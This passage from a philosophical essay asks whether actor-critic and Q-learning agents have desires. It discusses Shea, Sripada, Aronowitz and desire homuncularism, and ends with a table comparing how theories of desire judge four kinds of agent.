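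The actor and the critic can also diverge even though the same error updates both. Suppose an agent already chooses Left with probability 0.99, both step sizes are 0.5, and an unexpectedly large reward for Left produces an error of 1. The critic's estimate rises by 0.5, but the preference for Left rises by only 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.005, a hundredth as much.

Some kinds depend on a shared history. Two sparrows belong to one species because they share ancestors, but they are still separate birds. Similarly, the actor and the critic may be products of one process, because they learned from the same errors, without being a single desire.

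#### Which desires would split

The best objection to the fourth answer is that a split in an actor-critic agent doesn't show that human desire is split. People had called both minerals jade all along, but nobody learned the word "desire" from actor-critic programs. If explorers found a lake of clear, drinkable liquid that was a mixture of two unknown chemicals, they would conclude that the lake wasn't water, not that there is no such thing as water at home. Likewise, if an actor-critic agent has no single state behind its actions and its learning, the natural conclusion is that it lacks desires, not that people do. Human desire splits only if the human brain is divided in a similar way. The evidence about wanting and liking suggests some division but doesn't settle how deep it goes.

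A kind also needn't have a single essential property. According to Pober, most philosophers who use this method accept a version of Richard Boyd's "homeostatic property cluster" theory. On that theory, a kind can be a group of properties that occur together because of some mechanism. A holist could therefore accept that desire is a natural kind and that none of its roles is essential, provided some mechanism keeps motivation, pleasure and learning directed at the same things.

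### What could bind the parts into one desire

#### Unity of purpose

Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that agents need mechanisms to stop them from undermining themselves. For example, Shea wants both food and social status, and avoids gorging at a buffet because it would lower Shea's standing with friends. Someone who kept switching between putting food first and putting status first would end up with neither. Theories that infer an agent's goals from its behaviour already require some coherence, because they start from a coherent pattern of behaviour. Theories that look for real internal representations don't, so Shea thinks they must add a coherence requirement. The need for coherence also grows with the agent's abilities, because more complex ways of choosing actions create more opportunities for one action to defeat another.

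Shea is concerned with conflict between goals, but the requirement of coherence can also apply to the parts of one supposed desire. The part that drives learning and the part that selects actions should favour the same outcome. In a learning actor-critic agent, the prediction error tends to bring this about by making actions that turn out worse than predicted less likely. The frozen agent may be coherent when the engineer freezes it, but nothing would restore its coherence if a change in circumstances disrupted it.

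On this view, learning is important to desire but is not its essence. It keeps the agent's dispositions in line with what is rewarding for the agent, though only to a limited extent in a standard agent, which fails the devaluation test.

#### A common currency of value

Sripada proposes a "valuationist" model of human agency. De Font-Reaulx summarises it as the view that minds have simple, non-conceptual representations of expected value that guide behaviour. If a single scale of value guided both people's actions and their learning, wanting tea could consist in tea ranking high on that scale.

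Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv object that an agent can learn a policy without acting on values. In rock, paper, scissors, the optimal policy plays each move a third of the time, and these fractions aren't the values of the moves. Sripada replies that such an agent still compares outcomes on a single scale while it is learning, and that an optimal policy conveys information about value because it indicates which actions maximise value.

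The first part of this reply is right, but it limits what a common currency can connect. In an actor-critic agent, value connects the parts only during learning, so an agent whose learning is frozen still has its policy but no longer has a common currency. The second part holds only while the reward the agent trained on still applies. If someone reverses the rewards, the frozen policy stays the same and no longer indicates which actions are best.

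Sripada also describes a second level at which value could bring different parts together. Suppose a person's planning system gives option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while a learned policy recommends B. The policy's recommendation comes with no value to compare with 12. But the brain can still estimate the value of relying on each system, given its past accuracy, its speed and the effort it takes. Some evidence suggests that people do this. Kool, Gershman and Cushman found that people plan more when accuracy earns more, but only in tasks where planning improves accuracy. If people simply planned more whenever the stakes were high, they would do so in both kinds of task.

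Such an arbiter would help to make a planner and a set of habits into one agent. A standard actor-critic agent has only one system for choosing actions, so there is nothing to arbitrate between. Identifying an arbiter also wouldn't show us which state is the desire for tea, because an arbiter compares ways of deciding rather than the things the agent might want.

A place on a scale isn't about anything, so a desire also needs an object. In the talk on moral responsibility, Sripada suggests that attachment supplies one. A boy who enjoys athletic displays and the company of his father and friends may become attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The team then becomes a source of reward signals for him. This could explain how an inborn reward function gives rise to an acquired desire. It could also help unify that desire, since the boy's learning, feelings and plans would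 all concern the same team.

#### How the agent divides up possibilities

The actor's policy π(a|s) and the critic's value function V(s) both depend on which states s the agent distinguishes. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that the way people divide possibilities into states is itself part of what they value, and says the argument would work as well with "desire" in place of "value".

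Two agents with the same reward function can pursue different things if they divide their situations into states differently. Suppose an agent passes a door with tea behind it half the time and coffee the other half, and it can smell which. Tea brings a reward of 1, coffee 0, and walking on 0.6. An agent that treats both smells as the same state learns that opening the door is worth 0.5 on average, so it always walks on. An agent that separates the smells opens the door only for tea and averages 0.8.

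Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She explicitly rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy, yet she still plans lunch by asking, "should I have meat or dairy?" If she instead asked whether she wanted something spicy, she might eat something different. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, because her old values persist in how she divides her options.

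Aronowitz allows that the division into states sometimes only reflects an agent's values. If an engineer builds a robot to escape from hedge mazes, the best set of states is the one that best balances the quality of the robot's plans against the computation required. The reward function then determines the states, and there is no reason to look for values anywhere else. Human divisions have other sources. In one experiment, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when the direction of motion changed, which matches a difference between the two languages. Aronowitz counts these divisions as part of valuing because they carry information that a person's current rewards don't and have intelligible causes of their own.

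Another of Aronowitz's examples makes this conclusion less convincing. Hamza always picks the option that seems best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes rather than their coatings, though he knows that the coating matters more to birds. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about birds if he consistently overlooked such things, but it is at least as natural to say that he cares about them and plans badly. The division of possibilities clearly limits which desires an agent can have and act on, but it is less clear that the division is part of the desire. An agent that can't tell tea from coffee, for example, can't pursue tea in particular.

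A simple actor-critic agent usually resembles the maze robot, because its designer chooses the states to suit the task. The critic and actor share these states, which helps connect them because the critic's estimates and the actor's preferences concern the same situations. But shared states can't be enough, because the frozen agent divides up the world in the same way.

#### Desires made of simpler desires

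*Desire homuncularism* develops a more demanding proposal from late work by Daniel Dennett. On this proposal, a complex desire about the world must be built out of simpler desires belonging to the system's parts. The main example contrasts a corporation, which still aims at profit after replacing an employee, with a volunteer club, whose aims are a compromise among what its members want and so change when members join or leave. According to this view, the parts of a genuine mind help to make up its goals and don't merely serve them.

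By this standard, an actor-critic agent is like the corporation. An engineer could replace the actor, and the reward function would train the new one towards the same end. The proposal also implies that a single central goal is easier to satisfy by deception. For example, someone could satisfy a corporation's profit motive by altering a spreadsheet, but to deceive a club they would have to deceive each of its members.

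The comparison helps explain what it would mean for a goal to belong to a whole system, but it suits a person's overall aims better than a single desire. Nora's wish for tea, for example, doesn't look like a compromise among parts of her that each want something. The proposal also requires some desires that aren't made of others, or the analysis would never end. Following the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, it starts with physical processes that help sustain each other. Deciding whether such processes amount to even a simple kind of wanting is as hard as answering the question about the actor-critic agent.

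### Verdicts on four agents

The table applies the theories to four agents: an actor-critic agent that is still learning, the frozen policy, the critic without an actor, and a Q-learning agent that is still learning. It assumes that any agent with a reward function computes the reward from its own representations, as the reward theory requires.

| Theory | Learning actor-critic | Frozen policy | Critic without actor | Q-learner |
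|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple action-based theory | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Action-based theory with beliefs (Smith) | No | No | No | Perhaps, but only for reward |
| Pleasure-based theory | Probably not | No | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Reward theory (Arpaly and Schroeder) | Yes | No | Yes, unless the signal must reinforce something | Yes |
| Revised Reward Theory (Pober) | Only if it also represents outcomes | No | Only if it also represents outcomes | Only if it also represents outcomes |
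| Holistic functionalism (Lewis) | Only if several parts can form one state | No | No | Perhaps |
| Interpretationism (Davidson) | Yes, if its behaviour is coherent | Yes, if its behaviour is coherent | No | Yes, if its behaviour is coherent |
| No single kind | No | No | No | Perhaps |

The Q-learner's action values work rather like beliefs about how much reward each action will bring, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest value. It therefore comes close to meeting Smith's condition for desiring reward. It doesn't meet the condition for desiring tea, because it has no information about which action leads to tea. Action values both guide action and help to compute later errors, so a functionalist can identify a single state that plays both roles, and someone who expects desire to split has less reason to find a split here. The row for pleasure covers only whether a part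 of the agent plays pleasure's role, not whether the agent feels anything.

None of the four agents has desires on every theory, but in every row the Q-learner has at least as good a claim to desires as the learning actor-critic agent, which has at least as good a claim as the frozen policy or the critic alone. The second comparison is unsurprising, since the learning actor-critic agent contains the parts of both. The Q-learner's advantage is more informative, because it comes from using the same numbers to learn and to act. This brings the Q-learner closer to having the single state that most of the theories take desire to be.

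The theories rank the frozen policy and the critic without an actor differently. The frozen policy has the stronger claim to desires under the simple action-based theory and interpretationism, while the critic has the stronger claim under the reward theory. No theory in the table clearly attributes desires to both. A language model that developers train by reinforcement learning and then release without further training is, in its outward design, a frozen policy, so whether it has desires is one of the questions on which the theories disagree most.
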